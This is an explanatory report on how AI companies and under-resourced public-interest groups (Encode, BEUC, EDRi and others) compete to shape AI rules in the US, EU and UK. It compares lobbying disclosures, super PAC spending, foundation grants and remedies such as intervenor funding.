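# Funding and capacity of public-interest groups in AI policy contests

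## Who takes part in AI policy-making and why their resources differ

Governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the companies that build it are heavily involved. Charities, consumer bodies, trade unions, academics and campaigners also try to influence the rules. They usually have less money, fewer staff and less technical expertise than the companies, a gap known as resource asymmetry. In other regulated sectors, such as energy and finance, governments have tried to narrow such gaps with public money or with rules about whose views are heard.

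OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, both worked on California's SB 53. The bill, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI wrote to the governor's office asking that companies count as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. In August, while the bill was still being negotiated, a sheriff's deputy brought Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, a subpoena from OpenAI for his private communications about SB 53. The subpoena was formally part of OpenAI's legal fight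 with Elon Musk. Calvin called it intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are standard in litigation and that Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised legitimate questions.

A year later OpenAI hired three people for state policy alone. They were a former chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, a Republican policy specialist from Meta and someone with more than twenty years in cybersecurity policy, as Curi reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). They joined an existing global affairs team. The company had spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Encode had also grown, and by mid-2026 its staff page listed ten people, including Seve Christian, who had been the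 lead legislative staffer for SB 53 in California's legislature.

### What counts as a public-interest group

A public-interest group is an organisation that takes part in policy-making on behalf of people other than its owners or an industry's firms. The definition leaves out who funds the group, so that objections to a donor don't turn into arguments over what counts as a public-interest group.

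Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has previously received money from Musk. (The article's publisher has also received money from the institute.) Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode, which is compatible with this indirect link. Even if one billionaire paid all of Encode's bills, it would still be a public-interest group as long as it argued for the public and not for the billionaire's companies. But it would be fragile, and there would be good reason to ask who chose its priorities.

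The same reasoning covers a charity that takes a grant from an AI company. It stays in the category if it speaks for patients or parents, and leaves it if its job is to argue the company's case. Some cases are less clear. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's safety with technology, proposed a California ballot measure on AI in autumn 2025. OpenAI then proposed a narrower rival measure, which Common Sense called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", but the two later agreed on a joint text. Lapowsky reports that several child-safety and civil society groups have since spoken out about the deal. The alliance does not make Common Sense an industry body, but it is a reason to check the group's independence issue by issue.

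Outsiders cannot check who funds "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI asks advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as a popular movement. This standard is reasonable but hard to enforce where the law lets funders stay hidden.

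Trade unions count as public-interest groups because their members are workers, not firms. Some people would limit the term to groups whose members gain nothing from their cause, which would also exclude consumer groups whose members want lower bills. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that workers themselves must lobby on AI, alongside companies.

Creators' associations are harder to classify. The Recording Industry Association of America represents record companies, so it is a trade association. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) represents both songwriters and music publishers, so it only partly fits that category. Neither is poor, and Bloomberg Government found that ASCAP paid registered lobbyists more in 2025 than Apple or Anthropic did. Companies do not form a single bloc either. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists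 Now Work on AI* counted AI lobbyists from virtually every sector of the economy, and a hospital chain or a film studio may want quite different rules from an AI developer.

### Where AI rules are decided

In the United States, outside groups can try to influence AI policy in Congress and in the states. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current session by October 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. Groups ask members and their staff for meetings, offer draft text, and hope that a committee will call them as witnesses at a hearing. Few of these bills become law, so much of the policy-making has moved to the states. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which several big states pass similar laws and a national standard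 follows without Congress. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane singles out governors' offices as the place where final responsibility lies. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote an AI safety bill that the legislature had already passed. A group that can afford to testify at a public hearing may have no way to join the negotiations over such a rewrite.

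Under notice and comment, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments for a set period, often 30 to 60 days, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Anyone may file a comment for free. An agency that ignores a significant point risks having a court strike down the rule, which gives a well-argued comment some legal weight. But writing such a comment may take a lawyer, an economist and an engineer.

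AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. As of June 2026, OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs as a company, and that its president, Greg Brockman, supported one, Leading the Future, in a personal capacity.

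The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. It usually invites comments online first, and a full public consultation normally runs for twelve weeks. The draft then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. Each amends it, and negotiators from the three institutions settle the final text in closed meetings. To follow a law through this process, a group needs people in Brussels who know the responsible members of Parliament, and ideally contacts in national capitals, because ministers get their instructions there.

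The EU's AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, which committees at two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The committees meet for years. Most experts attend through their national standards body, and their employers generally pay for their time. A few European organisations representing consumers, workers and the environment have a right to take part but, unlike the national bodies, cannot vote.

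The United Kingdom relies more on discretion. A government department publishes a consultation paper, anyone may answer, and the department later publishes a response. Select committees, cross-party groups of members of Parliament, call for written evidence and choose whom to question in person. These committees can embarrass a minister but cannot change the law. Ministers choose whom to meet, and departments later publish lists of those meetings.

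### Olson's argument, and where it fails

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for why the public's side is short of money even though it represents far more people. He made the case in a 1965 book and condensed it in *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost one firm $100 million, and that without the rule ten million people would lose $20 each, or $200 million in all. Suppose also that either side could run a $1 million campaign that shifts the odds in its favour by five percentage points. That shift is worth $5 million to the firm, so the firm would pay for the campaign. It is worth more to the public, $10 million, but only $1 to each person, so no individual would spend $1 million on it.

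If they split the cost of the campaign, each person would pay ten cents for a benefit worth a dollar, but anyone who keeps the ten cents still gets the benefit if the others pay. One contribution covers a ten-millionth of the campaign and returns, on average, a ten-millionth of a dollar to the person who made it. Each person would also have to learn that the rule exists, which could easily take more than $20 worth of their time.

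According to Olson, groups can overcome this problem in two ways. A group may be small enough that each member notices what the others do and can bargain with them, as a few large firms can. Or it may have "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that reach individuals according to whether they contribute. Unions have used compulsory membership and picket lines, while doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers mostly lack such incentives, and Olson observed that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for their interests. The unemployed also lack them. By that logic, an illustrator who never gets hired because of AI has no equivalent of the union that an employed illustrator can join to bargain over AI.

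Yet public-interest groups exist, in AI as elsewhere, and the model as stated does not easily explain them. Donors are part of the explanation. Olson points out that when stakes are unequal, the party that wants the result most may pay for it alone while everyone else benefits without contributing. A foundation that cares intensely about AI risk fits this description well, except that it does not seek a financial return. The drawback is that the donor's concerns, rather than the size of the public's losses, may decide which causes get an organisation.

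Members also have moral motives. People give to campaigns from which they will never gain financially, and the calculation about ten cents does not apply to them. Political entrepreneurs start groups at their own expense because they care about the cause or want the career or reputation that comes with it. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode in 2020, aged 15. Olson allowed for "ingenious leadership" but treated it as rare.

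Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) relays a more radical objection from Gunnar Trumbull, a scholar of consumer politics, who argues that weak and diffuse groups have a political advantage. His main reason is legitimacy, since politicians find it easier to defend a policy that plainly serves millions of people than one that serves a few firms. Olson's theory seems to hold up best on obscure technical questions that get little public attention and worst on questions that voters care about, and AI policy includes many of both.

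### Regulatory capture

If only one side organises, officials hear mostly from that side. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's influence over regulators or lawmakers. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted by Dickinson in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. An agency without its own engineers has to ask somebody else how the technology works, and the companies have that knowledge.

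Some writers stretch the term "regulatory capture." *Brainrot* (2026) applies it to special interests other than the regulated industry, and *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* suggests that letting large AI firms significantly influence policy is already a form of capture. The second use is too broad, because a company can change a rule by pointing out a real mistake in it, which benefits the public. Showing capture requires evidence both that the industry influenced the policy and that the result serves the industry at the public's expense.

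People who agree that capture is a danger disagree about how to address it. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should pass fewer technology-specific laws, because incumbents will shape them, and should leave more to courts applying general law. Supporters of public-interest representation would rather give public-interest groups more resources. Their case depends on whether those resources change decisions.

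### Resources, capacity, access and influence

A group's capacity is what it can do with its resources of money and staff, such as read a draft law, commission research, attend meetings, and keep operating for years. Capacity does not always match resources. A grant tied to one project will not pay for a lawyer when the group is subpoenaed, while hiring someone who worked on a bill as a legislative aide adds knowledge that does not show up in a count of employees.

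Access is contact with decision-makers through meetings, hearings, advisory seats or accepted submissions. Invited access, which the policymaker initiates, is better evidence of a group's standing than a meeting the group requested. But capable groups can fail to gain access, and some people gain it for reasons that have little to do with their analysis. Lapowsky reports that Lehane is a friend of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and that Newsom's former chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, now works for OpenAI.

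Influence is a change in the decision that would not have happened without the group. It is by far the hardest of the four to observe, because nobody can see what would have been decided otherwise. For example, Lehane claims particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, and Calvin agrees that OpenAI weakened them. Newsom's spokesperson denies that any one stakeholder engineered the governor's decisions. Each has a motive, since lobbyists want to look effective, their opponents want to look outmatched, and governors want to look independent. In Illinois, OpenAI then endorsed a bill requiring outside audits, which the other two laws do not, and Calvin admitted to being pleasantly surprised. The company may have been responding to its critics, or it may have had other reasons.

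Spending figures are also hard to interpret because companies may spend most where they expect to lose. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that AI companies are spending record sums because the public is demanding regulation. If so, a large lobbying budget partly reflects the other side's strength. Influence can also occur without access to policymakers, as when a lawsuit or newspaper story forces a change, or when a legislator drops a bill for fear of a super PAC.

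### Three remedies

Intervenor funding, also called intervenor compensation, pays a participant's costs in a particular regulatory proceeding. California's utility regulator pays only participants who made a "substantial contribution", meaning they materially helped it reach its decision.

An advocacy grant pays an organisation to represent an interest over a period, whatever proceedings come up. A government can also set up a public advocate, a publicly funded office that is separate from the regulator and has a legal right to argue before it on behalf of consumers.

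Consultation rules specify whom an authority must consult, for how long, and how it must respond to the comments it receives. They are the cheapest of these measures, but they provide no funding, so a longer deadline helps only groups that already have someone to write a response.

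## Financial filings and grant lists: money and staff in the United States

US law makes much of the money in AI policy visible. Organisations report their federal lobbying every quarter, political committees report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), nonprofits publish their tax returns, and foundations usually announce their grants. Adding these figures would count some money more than once, because the same dollar can appear in several of them. For example, a company can give to a nonprofit, which gives to a super PAC, which passes the money to a sister committee that buys advertisements.

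### What the companies spend on lobbying

A federal lobbying report lists an organisation's total lobbying spending for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, along with its lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It leaves out which officials they met and what they asked for. It also doesn't divide the total by issue, so Microsoft's figure covers tax and immigration as well as AI. Lobbying of state governments, such as California's or New York's, mostly appears in separate state records. People count as lobbyists for a client only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a former senator who advises a company on strategy but never contacts former colleagues need not be listed.

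In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying. POGO calculated that this was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI developers. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. But Anthropic nearly tripled its spending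 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter spending by eleven technology, social media and AI companies, together with their trade associations, at $20 million.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, wrote that Anthropic alone had overtaken Nvidia by the second quarter, which looks wrong. Anthropic spent just under $2 million on lobbying that quarter. Stan's figures put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending at $3.17 million, which leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia in POGO's totals.

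These sums are modest for companies of this size, but tax law makes them hard for even a well-funded charity to match. Many US public-interest groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts but limits how much the charity may spend on influencing legislation. Charities can opt into a formula that sets the limit at 20 percent of the first $500,000 of annual spending, with the rate falling in steps to 5 percent on spending above that. Under this formula, a charity with a $2 million budget may spend $250,000 on lobbying. The formula also caps any charity's lobbying at $1 million a year, which is what OpenAI spent in the first quarter.

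The limit doesn't cover comments on an agency's proposed rule, so it matters most in Congress and the state legislatures. A group can also organise under section 501(c)(4), which has no such limit, but then its donors get no tax deduction, and many foundations can't or won't fund it.

### Who the lobbyists work for

For *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen researchers Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched U.S. House lobbying disclosures from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 people had reported lobbying on at least one of these in 2025, up 168 percent from 1,332 in 2022.

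That is 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Someone who mentioned AI once during a year of work on hospital payments counts the same as someone who worked only on AI, so the figure is not the share of lobbying that is about AI. But a keyword search also misses people who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers, as well as work that the disclosure law doesn't cover. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, whose consulting firm represents data center companies in the rule-making discussions of a regional electricity market.

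Lobbyists often have several clients, so the researchers also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 2025 pairings, or 82 percent. The other 1,094 involved clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups.

The upper limit for public-interest groups is 1,094, and the real number is probably well below it, because Tanglis and O'Grady don't separate unions and campaigners from universities, which lobby a great deal for their own research funding. The thirty largest clients were all companies or corporate trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce with 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

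Software and services firms had 1,448 pairings across 200 clients. Public Citizen reports this as 30 percent of the total, but that is roughly their share of corporate pairings, and their share of all 6,110 pairings is 24 percent. Neither percentage measures the AI industry, because the classification puts Google and Meta under media and entertainment, along with Netflix and News Corp. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation and has an interest in reporting a large number, but anyone can repeat the search.

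### Election money

Charities under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates. This keeps most established public-interest groups out of elections, and election spending in favour of AI regulation comes through other kinds of organisation.

A super PAC must name anyone who gives it more than $200 and report what it spends for or against each candidate. Two networks do most of the spending on AI. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It has a lead super PAC, an affiliate for each party (Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans), a group added later that backs candidates friendly to data centers, and a nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First started in response to Leading the Future and supports stronger regulation. It also has an affiliate for each party (Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending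 Our Values for Republicans) and a nonprofit, Public First Action.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | At least $25.9 million |
| Largest named donors to its super PACs | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic employees, over $3 million |
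| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Four people supplied nearly all of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs have disclosed. Andreessen and Horowitz founded a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles FEC data, puts the network's total receipts at $80.8 million, but the donations it lists by name add up to about $75.9 million. NOTUS reported a $5 million transfer from the lead committee to Think Big, which matches the difference, so the higher figure probably includes that money twice.

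Both figures are far below the $140 million that the network announced (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Some of the gap is presumably money that donors gave to Build American AI, and some may be pledges, but the filings don't show how much each accounts for.

Public First's donors are harder to trace. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). The only donor on record for about three-quarters of the committee's money is therefore a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its own donors. The lead committee's filings reveal more about where its money comes from. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a total of about $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees,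 $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee.

Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission, both affiliated with Leading the Future, had sent over 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the complaint is right, the public can see whom the committees supported but not which firms they ultimately paid.

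Leading the Future spread its $37.6 million over 50 races. Public First's $25.9 million is a minimum, because it combines $18.5 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent by the start of December with $7.4 million that Defending Our Values had spent by late October, as recorded in Citation Needed's *Public First*. At the October count, Public First's network had spent in only 14 races, and more than half of its money had gone to one candidate in a New York primary.

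The balance also shifted during the year. In June the side that favours regulation was ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Transformer figures published by Fortune (2026). That count seems to include committees outside the Public First network. Leading the Future later overtook the pro-regulation side. An Intercept analysis, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the Leading the Future network had put just $7.4 million into general election races by October 26 while reporting $34 million in cash.

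Heavy campaign spending can frighten legislators even when the candidates it backs lose. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. The AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, on a Senate race in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

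### AI company money on both sides

Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, also told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." This is false in elections, where the network that favours regulation has raised tens of millions of dollars, much of it from an AI company and its staff.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic had ruled out using the first gift for political advertisements, although many people assumed it would pay for them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed this restriction some months later. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were only for public education and policy work and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state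 or local office.

The effect of the condition on Anthropic's gifts depends on what Public First Action would have done without them. If it would have paid for the same education work anyway, the gifts free an equal amount of other donors' money for elections, and the condition mostly affects bookkeeping. If the group expanded its education work because of the gifts, the condition has its apparent effect. Determining which happened would require much more detailed accounts than the public ones.

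Anthropic is the main funder among the super PACs' named donors, but it has given less than half of the nonprofit's money, so Citation Needed goes too far in describing the whole network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. When Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) appeared at the end of June, Anthropic had given the first $20 million, at most a quarter of the total. Even with the second gift, its share would be 40 percent or less. The rest comes from donors whom the public mostly can't identify.

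Critics suspect that Anthropic is paying for rules that would suit its business. The company asks for independent evaluation of the most powerful models, civil penalties, and government power to block a dangerous release, all of which would burden Anthropic too. It also asks for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Sincere concern and commercial interest can lead to the same proposal, so knowing who paid doesn't show which one motivated it. But because Anthropic's money is part of Public First's budget, that budget doesn't measure what the public can raise on its own.

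### Where other groups get their income

A nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, shows its income, spending, number of employees, legal fees and senior salaries, but the public copy omits donors' names. A group whose financial year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so returns for 2025 are only now appearing, and those for 2026 may not appear until late 2027. The smallest groups file a brief electronic notice with no accounts, and a project housed inside a larger charity does not file its own return.

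Foundation announcements come out sooner than financial filings and name the recipients, but readers can easily mistake a pledge for a grant. In 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation described as a $500 million initiative over five years. That averages $100 million a year. Each foundation makes its own grants in areas that fit the initiative, and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors makes joint grants.

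The title of the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* can mislead, because the pooled fund had awarded only $8 million in its first round. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that starts with community discussions in libraries. The other $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

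The pooled fund's first awards equal 1.6 percent of the $500 million pledge. The foundations' separate grants also count towards the pledge, so the low share isn't evidence that they are breaking their word. Totaling those grants would require going through ten grant databases. Groups can't use pledged money for next year's payroll until they receive it.

Much of the money isn't for policy work. The recipients include the Pulitzer Center, for training journalists, and Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and public memory. The AI Now Institute's grant is for policy research, and only the description of the Center for Democracy and Technology's grant includes legislative and regulatory engagement. Private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying, although they can give general support to a charity that lobbies. If an employee costs $150,000 a year with benefits and office space, $500,000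 pays for three people for a little over a year. Anthropic's gifts to a single nonprofit totaled five times the first round of grants.

A second set of donors worries mainly about catastrophic risks from AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute owes its independence largely to one 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, worth about $665 million at the time. It runs its own advocacy and has funded Encode. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has backed several groups that lobby, including Encode.

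These donors have historically preferred research. In 2025 a former employee of one advocacy group estimated that about $20 million a year went to direct advocacy on AI risk, or 2.5 percent of all spending on AI safety. This was a rough guess based on public grant lists, with a stated range of 1 to 15 percent. The estimate now looks dated because of Public First Action's $80 million, though much of that network's money goes to elections rather than meetings with congressional staff.

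Members provide steadier income than foundation grants. Consumer Reports takes in more than $200 million a year, mostly from people who want its product tests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, has about a tenth of that income, over 30,000 members and more than a hundred employees. Both are much larger than Encode, which has ten staff, but AI policy is one of many subjects they cover, and their tax returns don't show how many people work on it. Unions also collect dues every month, whether or not a foundation likes their position on AI, but most of that money pays for bargaining and organising. Unions report more than charities do, because the larger ones must itemise major payments, including political ones, in annual filings with the Department of Labor.

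Companies also fund nonprofits directly or through foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit parent created a $50 million fund in 2025 and gave most of it to about 200 organisations, largely community groups with no role in AI regulation. The Partnership on AI, one of ten groups to receive $500,000 from Humanity AI, was founded by the large technology companies and brings them together with academics and campaigners, so only part of its budget should count as public-interest capacity.

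### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk, including a licensing system for the most powerful models. In about two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and eight briefings that reached over 150 congressional staffers. The center's staff say three offices accepted their edits to draft bills. The organisation ran out of money and closed in 2025.

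One former employee, writing after the closure, partly blamed funders. By this account, major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists and tended to fund work they understood. A research grant also produces a paper that a funder can read, while a good relationship with a committee aide may produce nothing for years and then matter a great deal in one week. Funders who did consider advocacy held it to a higher standard than research because they feared that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue.

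The same former employee admitted serious mistakes. The centre hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funding world said that these problems, more than a general dislike of advocacy, explained why the funding stopped. The former employee came to give that explanation more weight, and conceded that nobody really knows how much the centre achieved.

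I̶t is hard to separate the two explanations with one case.

A group deserves to lose its grants if it is poorly run, but it can also lose them because three or four foundations have the same preferences. The centre's closure shows how little protection such a group has. A company that hires the wrong lobbyist replaces them the next quarter. By contrast, when the centre closed, most of its contacts from more than 400 meetings were lost, and no other organisation immediately took over its model legislation.

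### Legal costs

In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a very small watchdog group.

OpenAI said that several groups had campaigned against its restructuring after Musk sued to stop it, and that it wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating them. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's position on the restructuring, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about its funding. It is less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's private communications about SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

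A subpoena is routine work for a company's legal department, but a group with three employees has to take someone off its policy work or hire a lawyer, even if it has no documents to hand over. Legal fees eventually appear on the group's tax return, but the lost working time does not. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the organisation after it received its subpoena.

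## Registers, budgets and surveys: money and staff in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Companies disclose less about their lobbying in the EU than in Washington, where they file quarterly spending reports. In the EU they make a yearly entry in the Transparency Register, a public database that the European Commission, Parliament and Council run together. The UK publishes even less, and outsiders cannot see what a company spends on its own lobbyists there. However, the EU asks nonprofits on its register to name their main funders, which American tax returns leave out.

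### What the EU register records

Registration is voluntary, but a lobbyist who skips it will find it hard to meet a commissioner or get a pass to the European Parliament. A company or trade association declares its annual spending on EU lobbying as a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999. It also declares how many people lobby and for how much of their time, which gives a number of full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half the week lobbying count as one. Like an American filing, the entry doesn't break down spending by subject.

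Organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have followed a different rule since September 2021. They declare their whole budget and main funders, and have no option to give a lobbying figure. Their entries therefore can't be compared in euros with those of commercial organisations. A consumer body that spends most of its income on product testing could appear to spend more on lobbying than a chip company. Staff numbers are a better comparison because both sides count them in the same way.

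Nobody can fine an organisation for a false entry, and some entries are plainly wrong. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the campaign group LobbyControl and its partner Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the example of the European Biogas Association, which declared a lobbying budget of under €100,000 but also twelve full-time lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to outside consultants.

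In 2025, the two groups complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries, and the investigation led to €47.7 million of changes. Only €2.45 million of that was additions, although LobbyControl stresses under-reporting, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. The companies caught under-reporting included Nestlé, which added €850,000. In the 2026 data, the entries that looked inflated came from organisations with no Brussels office or parliamentary passes, and the researchers removed them. The raw register total is therefore probably too high, while a total for well-known companies is probably too low.

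### The digital industry's budget and staff

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl produced the broadest recent count, adding up the register entries of 733 companies and associations in the digital industry. Together these declared €151 million a year in lobbying spending (TechCentral.ie, 2025), up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). The number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 in the two years to 2025 (The Brussels Times, *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*), compared with 720 members of the European Parliament.

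The researchers counted each organisation's spending at the bottom of its declared band. This can miss half of what a small firm in the €100,000 to €199,999 band spends, though the error matters less for the largest companies. Dividing the budget by the number of staff gives about €170,000 per lobbyist, which has to cover consultants, events and commissioned studies as well as salaries.

A newer count, from May 2026, covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so its total isn't comparable with October's. It includes 23 technology companies and associations, which declare €73 million between them, 58 percent more than the sector's biggest spenders declared in 2020. These 23 account for roughly half of the industry's declared budget, and the other 700 or so organisations account for the rest.

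Meta declares spending €10 million or more a year on EU lobbying, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Seven months earlier, Euronews (2025) reported €7 million for Apple. Amazon declared €1.75 million in 2020, and some of the fivefold increase since then may come from fuller reporting instead of more lobbying. Even so, these companies spend less in Brussels than in Washington, where Meta spent $5.9 million in a single quarter, about twice its declared EU rate.

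### The public-interest groups in Brussels

Four groups come up repeatedly in EU debates on AI. BEUC is the umbrella body for national consumer organisations. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital-rights groups, AlgorithmWatch is a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, and Access Now defends human rights online worldwide.

In recent years BEUC has had an annual budget of several million euros, largely from members' fees and EU grants. Some members of the European Parliament object to EU funding for campaigners. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch have each had budgets in the low millions. Access Now has had more than $10 million, but it spends much of that outside Europe. These budgets pay for rent, accountants, conferences and, in AlgorithmWatch's case, investigations, as well as lobbying. Comparing EDRi's total income with Meta's €10 million therefore understates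 the already wide gap in lobbying money.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Strength in small numbers* that Europe has very few independent organisations working on technology policy, and that the many new coalitions make the field look more crowded than it is. The same groups join several coalitions, so an official who receives letters from five of them may be hearing from the same few dozen people. Most of the groups have specialised in one technology or one tradition, such as consumer protection or human rights, because nobody has funded them to do more. The think tank would benefit from more funding, but readers can easily check its point about coalitions against the membership lists.

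### The European AI & Society Fund

All four groups have received money from the European AI & Society Fund, whose small team makes grants from money pooled by foundations. It has awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *About Us* page. By its own declarations, the digital industry spends that much on EU lobbying in less than five weeks. In 2025 the Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

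*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the Fund secured €10 million in pledges over 18 months. The Dutch Postcode Lottery has given €1 million, and the Hewlett Foundation is another partner. *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* announced funding from Luminate, which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Omidyar's wider philanthropic group also supports the Fund through its AI Collaborative. Some of the money therefore comes from older technology fortunes, although none of these donors is an AI developer.

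The Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* sets three objectives: to build a stronger community of public-interest groups, bring more money into the field and help funders and groups plan together. The Fund will keep offering flexible grants that let groups maintain their staff, and will add targeted grants in areas such as climate and labour. It also wants groups to have income free of corporate ties, which would rule out gifts like Anthropic's to Public First Action.

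#### What an average grant buys

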